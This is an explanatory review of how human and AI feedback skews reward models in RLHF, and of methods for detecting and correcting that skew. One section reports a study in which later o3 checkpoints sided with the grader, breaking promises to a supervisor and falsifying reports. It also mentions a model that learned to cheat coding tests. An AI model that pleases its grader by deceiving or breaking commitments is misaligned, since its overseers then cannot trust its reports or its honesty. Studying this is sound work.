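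In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, accounting for the rater's limited view led to the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never found it. In one of those three cases, the labels didn't determine the right reward, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. Applying the method to real annotators would require a good estimate of what each of them believes about things they can't see. The researchers prove that small errors in this estimate cause only small errors in the reward, provided the labels can determine the reward.

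### Does the model learn to please the grader?

A policy can score well by learning what its raters want the task to achieve, or by learning what the grading process rewards. Both lead to the same answers whenever the grading is right, so normal training results can't show which one the policy learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. There, the grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training.

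The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code while users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law called for another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used the style its grader rewarded more often than the second copy did, the model was following the grader's preference over the competing one. The documents had to set the grader against someone else because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

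They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little between versions.

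A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then given a task it couldn't complete without that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
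|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. With the right documents, the late version looked more honest than the early one, but its honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models, each to please a particular party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

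The evidence for growth during training comes from one run, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Because the grader was automated, the study does not show that models learn to please human annotators in the same way.

If models learn to seek whatever is rewarded, correcting skewed labels may achieve less than it seems to. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour might only update such a model's beliefs about what is rewarded. A model that flattered users because the reward favoured it could stop when the reward changed, then start again wherever it expected flattery to be rewarded. Under the corrected reward, its answers would look the same as those of a model that had learned to be frank.

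### When more care helps

Evaluators made some of these mistakes because they were rushed. Wen and colleagues used passages that take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but evaluators had only three minutes. The answers that counted as correct came from readers with no time limit. More time would probably have reduced the evaluators' errors, though the researchers did not test this on the trained models' answers.

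More time to judge an answer doesn't help a rater who lacks the necessary information or expertise. A rater who reads a log twice still won't find a failure that the log doesn't record, and a user who gives a thumbs-up after one conversation can't yet know how months of flattery will affect them. Someone who can't follow a program may study it for an hour and still miss the fault.

Adding raters with the same limits can make their majority verdict less accurate, as it does with any bias that raters share. The highest error rate that Wen and colleagues recorded was 58.5%. If 15 people judge an answer independently and each has that error rate, their majority verdict is wrong 75% of the time.

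A developer can reduce the influence of labels from people who are unlikely to know the answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well each annotator's judgement is likely to match what they really value. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. But this only makes better use of what annotators already know. If none of them can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the developer has to provide the missing information, find an expert, or give annotators tools for checking answers. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, accuracy rose from near guessing to 72% with no new preference labels.

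## How can skew be detected and corrected?

To find a skew, a developer needs something to compare with the labels or the reward. More labels from the same people won't help, because they will reflect the same habits. Researchers have instead changed one feature of an answer at a time, traced the effect of individual labels, and compared reward models with trusted judgements from other sources.

### Changing one feature of an answer

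Long answers often score higher than short ones, but they usually contain more information too, so either length or information could explain the higher scores. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, so any difference in score should come from that feature.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. In one pair, the plain answer says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that the model's own writing style would affect both.

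For each feature, researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view. The models they tested disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, the four reward models disagreed with it more than half the time.

Comparing reward models' choices with people's helps to distinguish a skew in the models from a taste they share with people. The models favoured the version with lists in 89.5% of cases, but people preferred it about as often, so they disagreed in only about 15% of cases. In the sycophancy comparison, the models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. This can happen because the same overall rate can come from choosing the flattering version in different pairs. If a person and a model each picked it at random half the time, they would disagree on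 half of all pairs.

Across the five features, people mildly disfavoured answers with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). The training data may partly explain this difference. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.18. Jargon may have accompanied real expertise in those answers, and the reward model could have learned to reward the jargon itself.

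To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Fine-tuning on these pairs cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the altered version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit varied greatly by feature, and scores on RewardBench barely changed.

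| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The last two features got slightly worse because the reward models hadn't favoured them more than people did to begin with. Such overcorrection is likely because the added feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. Some of these small rises could also be due to chance, since each feature had 100 test pairs.

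The test treats the majority of three people as correct, so it can't expose a mistake that most people make. It also covers only features that somebody thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find other features, which generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and filters them with counterfactual checks. It found six likely biases in one reward model, including preferences for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining on data built from such findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias, with little loss of general accuracy.

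### Tracing a skew to individual labels

A developer who knows that a reward model favours length may still want to know which labels taught it to. The direct method is to remove one label, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every label. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model:

influence of label i = −(∇L_trusted)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

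Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i, L_trusted is the total loss on a small set of labels the developer trusts, and ∇ is the slope of each loss with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. If label i has a positive influence, giving it more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

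In a reward model whose only parameter is a bonus for length, if the trusted labels favour short answers, the loss on them rises as the bonus grows, while the loss on a label favouring a long answer falls. The two slopes have opposite signs, so their product is negative. The minus sign in the formula makes the result positive, which marks the label as harmful.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for an 8-billion-parameter model by approximating H and compressing the stored slopes. Compressing the slopes for 100,000 labels took about 11 hours, and calculating the influence took another minute and a half.

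They tested the method on 15,000 labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one copy they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The trusted sets contained 2,629 pairs whose preferred answer was helpful and concise, and 171 whose preferred answer was helpful and not sycophantic.

Influence functions scored a randomly chosen reversed label higher than a randomly chosen untouched one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other statistical detectors reached about 60%. Influence functions also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

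An 80% success rate is high enough to help decide which labels to review, but too low to justify deleting them automatically. If the scores of reversed and untouched labels follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the roughly 980 labels reversed for length would also flag about 1,640 untouched ones. More than three-quarters of the flagged labels would be untouched, and these would be false alarms unless they were already wrong.

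The researchers also looked for mistakes in Anthropic's original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels the method flagged as most suspicious to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. A reviewer who checked the flagged labels would therefore find between three and four times as many mistakes as one who checked the same number at random.

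The results depend on the trusted set, since a set biased towards long answers would make the method flag labels in favour of short ones. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the trusted pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%.

Influence scores might also help annotators improve. In a simulation, an expert called Alice labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert called Bob labelled 8,218. Both scored answers by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob weighted these qualities wrongly. The researchers used Alice's labels to find Bob's most helpful and most harmful ones, then adjusted his weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Real annotators would be harder to correct, because they may disagree about how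 correct an answer is as well as how much correctness matters.

### Comparing a reward model with its own labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures of what a reward model has learned from a dataset. It applies these measures to two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one from before training on Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs and one from after.

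The first measure, feature imprint, is the extra reward that goes with a feature when other features stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features, and the researchers fitted

r = αᵢ + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + β₁₉t₁₉

where tⱼ is 1 if the answer has feature j and 0 if not, αᵢ is a constant for each pair, and βⱼ is the imprint. (The researchers dropped features that overlapped too closely with others.) Training on Anthropic's data changed the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward had moved towards what the dataset was meant to teach, but style still counted.

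Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. Training reduced it from 43% to 26%. Both figures come from the training dataset, so the trained model still contradicted about a quarter of the labels it had learned from. The table groups the pairs by how the ranking changed and shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label, counting only pairs where it judged one answer better.

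| Reward model's ranking | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

On pairs where the reward model never matched the label, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward model. Many of those labels may be mistakes, although both models could also be making the same mistake. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so many labels record a choice between nearly equal answers. Resistance is therefore a poor target for training, because a reward model with zero resistance would have memorised every careless label in the dataset.

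The third measure, alignment robustness, tests whether rankings change when the tone of the text changes. Another model rewrote 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the share of rankings that matched the human label fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a clear effect. The odds that a ranking became wrong rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

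Feature imprint and alignment robustness depend on which features the researchers chose and on a language model's labels for those features. Revel and colleagues found that some of these labels changed when a different model assigned them. Measuring alignment resistance only requires comparing rewards with human labels, but the explanation for it relies on GPT-4 Turbo's judgement.

### Why accuracy on new pairs can mislead

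Developers commonly test preference training by holding back some labelled pairs and checking how often the model ranks them correctly. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass this test and still be unable to write a usable answer. The researchers trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and ranked answers by the average log-probability the model gave their tokens. One Llama-2 model put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 new lists about driving decisions. When asked to write its own answer, it almost always repeated the meaningless fragment "textt".

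This can happen because the training loss depends only on differences between answers. Suppose the average log-probability per token starts at −1 for the preferred answer and −1.5 for the rejected one, and training changes these to −31 and −33. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 2, so the ranking looks more secure. But the model will now almost never write either answer, and the probability they lost has gone to other text.

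Li and colleagues traced the failure to a shift in the model's internal activations that was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers. In four runs that collapsed, the shift lowered the log-probabilities of both answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. Adding the shift to an untouched model reproduced the collapse, but random shifts of the same size did not.

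Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed completely, but under a loss that kept pushing answers apart until the gap reached about 42 per token. Ordinary DPO stops pushing at about 0.3 and did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was still misleading. Across 17 Llama-2 runs with various losses and settings, the models that ranked new pairs most accurately tended to write the worst answers, according to two outside reward models (correlations of −0.78 and −0.79). Better ranking may not have caused the worse answers, because the runs that ranked best had also moved the most probability away from ordinary text.

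A separate reward model can't fail in exactly this way, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But its accuracy test can similarly miss errors, because the test pairs contain answers that already exist, while optimisation searches for new ones that score higher. Style can also hide a reward model's weaknesses on existing answers. *SteerRM* (2026) cites tests on RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style, in which many reward models did little better than guessing on the hardest comparisons.

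### Losses that tolerate random flips

Correction methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know. Symmetric losses require very little: only that mistakes are random and affect fewer than half the labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace the logistic loss with a loss ℓ that satisfies

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

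where z is the reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser, and K is a constant. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), for which K is 1. If random mistakes flip a share e of labels, the expected loss becomes

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

The last term is constant, and 1 − 2e is positive whenever e is below one half, so the same reward minimises the loss with or without the flips. The sigmoid loss also can't exceed 1 on any label. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can have a large effect on the model.

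However, a symmetric loss preserves the order of answers but not the size of the reward differences, which determine how far a given τ will move the policy.

In a test of picking the larger of two handwritten digits, with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the logistic loss. The researchers then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two preference datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answers to reference answers after training with either ordinary DPO or DPO with the sigmoid loss.

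| Labels flipped | Anthropic-HH, DPO | Anthropic-HH, sigmoid | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss was ahead by 5.2 points with 40% of the labels flipped, but it was already ahead by 3.0 points with none flipped. It may have reduced the effect of mistakes in the original labels, or it may suit this dataset for some other reason.

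Random labelling errors are easier to correct than systematic ones because the better answer keeps its majority. Suppose answer A is correct and answer B is wrong but fluent, and 60% of annotators prefer B. The labels would look the same if B were better and random mistakes had flipped 40% of them. A symmetric loss ranks B first in both cases, which is wrong in the first. No loss can rank the answers correctly in both cases from these labels alone, because the data are identical.

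In the first case, e is 0.6, so 1 − 2e is negative and training favours the wrong order. A low average error rate does not prevent this, because the order of each pair depends on that pair's own error rate. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes errors do not depend on the particular answers.

### Setting aside labels that contradict their neighbours

Another approach looks for doubtful labels by assuming that similar answers deserve similar ratings. Pan and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items with another. They match recorded labels with the reward model's predictions at a cost of

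cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

The first term is the distance in meaning between answers i and j, computed from the numbers z that a language model assigns to each text. The second is how far the label rᵢ on answer i is from the prediction r̂ⱼ for answer j. A match has a small total when the two answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Standard optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues match only a share κ of the labels, leaving out those that are hardest to match. They train the reward model on the matched labels and repeat the matching as its predictions change. The best κ was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels.

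They tested this on ratings of single answers rather than comparisons, after flipping some of the training labels. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced mean squared error on clean test data from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Older methods for handling noisy labels achieved most of this reduction, with best results of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 on the same three datasets. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new rewards also became slightly safer, scoring 0.745 instead of 0.727 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests.

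Choosing κ is hard without knowing how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues ran error-detection software on public datasets, and it flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data. A developer who assumed that every flagged label was wrong would set κ to about 0.61 and discard many labels that reflect honest differences of taste, along with the mistakes.

Shared errors can make this method discard the best annotators' labels. If most annotators rate confident but wrong medical answers as good, each of those labels has many similar neighbours with the same rating, so it is easy to match. A careful annotator's low rating differs from those around it, so the method is likely to leave it out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. Source-aware cleaning, described earlier, has a similar weakness when its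 reward models share the annotators' habits.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

To correct a shared error, a developer needs outside information about which judgements it affected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get it from a language model that estimates whether each chosen answer reflects a known cognitive bias. They add a multiplier β to the Bradley-Terry model and set it separately for each comparison:

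P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets where β starts to fall steeply, and k sets how steeply. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.95 when D is 0.2 and 0.05 when D is 0.8. Because D depends on the chosen answer rather than the question, an annotator who avoids a common trap keeps almost full influence.

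One such trap is the Linda problem from psychology. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The researchers tested their method on two collections of questions about such biases, one covering 8 biases and the other 29. They created the labels by rule, so that three favored the biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer. On the larger collection, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.7%, far below the 25% of labels that favored the correct answer. Training with a variable β instead raised it to 67.6%.

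The variable β lets one reliable label outweigh several suspect ones. When the reward difference is zero, each label pulls on it in proportion to its β. With the values above, three biased labels pull with a combined strength of 0.15, against 0.95 for the correct one. If the language model were less certain and the values were 0.4 and 0.6, the biased labels would outweigh the correct one by 1.2 to 0.6. The larger the biased majority, the more sharply the language model must distinguish biased labels from correct ones. Correct answers fell from 82.7% when the labels were evenly split to 53.5% when five biased labels opposed each correct one.

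The judge's ability to recognise each bias limited the results. For the 21 kinds of bias where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, correct answers were over 80 percentage points more common than with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point. The researchers also used 20 examples of each bias to find where the judge tended to misidentify the biased answer, and reversed its scores there. This required knowing the right answers to several hundred questions in advance.

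Errors on these questions are easier to correct than a preference for flattery or length, because the questions have accepted right answers. The labels also contained only the errors the researchers had added. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally.

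### Removing a feature from the reward

When a developer knows which feature is causing the skew, the most direct remedy is to remove its effect on the reward. Most of this work concerns answer length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's data. *ODIN* (2024) separates content quality from length inside the reward model. This produced better scores for a given level of verbosity with two training algorithms. The paper also found that length penalties and other training adjustments were hard to tune together.

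Later work allows for the possibility that length helps up to a point and then stops mattering. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve to the relation between length and reward before removing it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) presents a method that needs no retraining. The method identifies individual neurons that track five surface features and replaces each neuron's activity with its median value. The agreement penalty described earlier targets one known feature and acts during optimisation.

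Overcorrecting is also a mistake. Suppose long answers score 0.2 higher, and half of that reflects useful detail. Subtracting the full 0.2 would undervalue the detail by 0.1, which is as large as the original error. Counterfactual pairs, in which one answer has more words but the same content, can help estimate how much to subtract.

The skew can also move to a related feature. Suppose annotators favour long answers by 0.2 and don't care about lists, but 80% of answers with lists are long, compared with 30% of answers without them. If a developer prevents the reward model from using length but trains it on the same labels, lists will help to predict what annotators chose, so the reward model will give them a bonus of about 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.1.

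With τ = 0.1, that bonus raises the share of answers with lists from 50% to 73%. Without the correction, the share would have risen to 68%, because lists would have spread along with length. The share of long answers still rises from 55% to 67%, compared with 90% without the correction. In this example, it would be better to let the reward model use length while it is being fitted to the labels and drop the length term afterwards.

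*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines this problem in general. The problem arises when a reward model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality, and standard ranking benchmarks can't detect it. A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that when researchers applied a length correction to a new kind of data, the correlation between length and reward in one model rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

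After correcting each feature, a developer has to measure the others, both in the reward model and in the trained policy's answers. A developer can also correct several features at once. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models this way, the models improved on length, jargon and vagueness without losing general accuracy.

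## Does replacing people with AI feedback reduce the skew?

A developer can use a language model to compare the answers instead of correcting people's labels. This removes some human errors, such as lapses of attention. But an AI judge has its own biases, and if it learned from human preferences, it may share the skew the developer wants to avoid.

### The case for fewer human labels

The simplest argument for AI feedback is cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid about eight cents for each human label on a short social-media comment and about a tenth of a cent for each label from GPT-5.2. The gap is wider for longer material. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) employed more than 50 annotators for two months to compare answers about images and videos. An image question with long answers took over eight minutes on average.

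Cheap AI labels also make bad instructions easier to fix. If human annotators have misunderstood the task, having them relabel everything may double the project's cost. An AI judge can relabel the whole dataset in a few hours, and nobody has to reread distressing material.

An AI judge can also apply written principles that anyone can read and object to, whereas outsiders can only infer a crowd's standard from thousands of choices. Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this approach, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles, then learned from the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of new answers using such principles, and its choices became the preference labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The principles did not prevent overoptimisation. With too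 much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases telling people they were valued and cared for.

If a program can test an answer, the developer may not need preference judgements from people or AI. A test suite gives the same result no matter how confident the explanation beside the code sounds. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct rather than for seeming correct, evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers.

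### The habits of AI judges

Many AI judges favour answers in a particular position. Developers can handle this fairly easily by randomising the order or averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders. The bias then favours no feature of the answers, so it acts as random error. With random ordering, a judge that picks the first answer on 20% of pairs regardless of content would flip about 10% of the labels.

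Changing the order in which an AI judge sees two texts doesn't remove its preference for longer ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini had versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from successive stages of training judge pairs of short stories. When asked which story was more creative, the fully trained versions favoured longer stories more strongly than the pretrained ones did. When they were asked which story was better, Zephyr's preference for length still grew with training, but OLMo-2 moved towards shorter stories.

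Nik Khah and Bahreini found less evidence for another common worry, that training teaches judges to favour predictable writing. Earlier studies had found that AI judges score predictable text higher than people do and favour their own writing. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked judges which story was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point during training. Because they used only ten prompts, they could not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Each judge read only the other family's stories, so the experiment did not test whether judges favour their own.

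The wording of the question mattered much more. As a basic check, the researchers paired each story with a copy whose words were in random order. When asked which was more creative, the pretrained Zephyr model chose the real story 88% of the time, but after supervised fine-tuning it chose the scrambled one 87% of the time. Every version passed when asked which story was better. A poorly chosen word might confuse some human annotators, but it can spoil every label in the dataset if they all come from a single AI judge.

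Skew in human feedback can also reach an AI judge through its training. The Claude 2 reward model, which tended to favour responses that endorsed misconceptions, was trained for helpfulness on human labels. If a developer replaced annotators with a judge trained on similar labels, the judge's feedback would reflect some of the same preferences.

An AI judge's consistency can make a small skew larger. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 53% of the time, because only a few of them care about length. An AI judge with a slight preference for length might choose the longer answer on almost every such pair, since nothing else separates the two. If it does so 95% of the time, the reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model rises from 0.12 to 2.9. Recording the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts, as Constitutional AI did, can keep the preference closer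 to its true size, provided the probabilities are accurate.

Adding AI judges helps less than adding the same number of independent people. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of these studies, nine leading AI judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.44. Better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

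### Human and AI labels side by side

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Google, 2023), the best-known direct comparison, compared a summarisation model trained on human preference labels with one trained on labels from a language model. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of the starting model 73% of the time, and the second model's 71% of the time. They liked the two trained models equally when comparing them directly. AI labels can therefore produce answers that people like just as much, but if the labels and the people judging the results share a skew, this kind of test cannot reveal it.

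Hakimi and colleagues made a more recent comparison under closely matched conditions, though they trained hate-speech classifiers rather than chatbots. The task was to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Six crowd-workers and two language models answered the same two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively.

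The researchers then trained four small classifiers on labels from each source and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. The table shows macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to hostile and non-hostile comments. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
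| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| Cost of labels | $316 | $4 | $28 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels worked about as well as human labels for three classifiers and better for ModernGBERT. The larger set of AI labels beat the human labels on three of the four classifiers at about a tenth of the cost, but german-bert got worse with more AI labels. With 3,800 labels, the open model Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than people, and with the larger set it did about as well.

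These averages don't show a large error that both models share. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 found hostility 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 found it 55 points more often. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that both models reacted to border vocabulary combined with negative language, whatever the writer's position. There were too few such comments to affect the overall score much, but a platform that used these labels could remove ordinary criticism of border policy.

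Better instructions removed some other errors. When GPT-5.2 was asked in a single question whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, it flagged comments about welfare and economic competition 28.7 points more often than people did. Splitting the question in two cut the gap to 0.7 points. The crowd-workers had needed the same change, because they agreed poorly in a pilot that used a single question.

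The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels. Human moderators who review only the uncertain cases would miss these confident errors. Some of the extra confidence may come from the larger training set.

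The comparison is inherently limited because the crowd-workers' majority view defined the right answers. An independent expert agreed with that majority on 88% of a sample. The researchers had also used a language model to find relevant comments and GPT-5.2 to choose a mix for people to label, so AI judgement helped determine what the test contained.

### Judging research proposals

AI judges do much worse on some open-ended expert work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers would match them on an estimated 77%. The 60% figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing.

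To build the test, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has the 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

The human figure of 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

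The models' errors were partly systematic. When the same question had inspired both proposals, the models often focused on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs inspired by different questions. This and its overall score imply that it was right on only about four of the other 18, where guessing would give nine. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points.

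Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. However, there were too few pairs to rank individual models reliably.

A model with a low score may still judge research well, because it may use different criteria from those of the ten researchers. Agreement rates alone can't show which criteria lead to better research.

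### Automatic checks also make mistakes

A program that checks answers can reject correct ones or accept wrong ones. Suppose it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, which also measures how much random label flips weaken a preference. A model can learn from the reward when J is positive, but it learns more slowly when J is small. When J is zero, the reward carries no information, and when J is negative, wrong answers earn higher rewards on average than correct ones. J can be calculated from the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for several checkers of mathematical answers.

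| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, on the MATH-500 benchmark | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on a separate test | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Rule-based grading programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Unit tests tend to err by passing faulty code, because the tests may not cover the fault. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests.

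Some models tolerate many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

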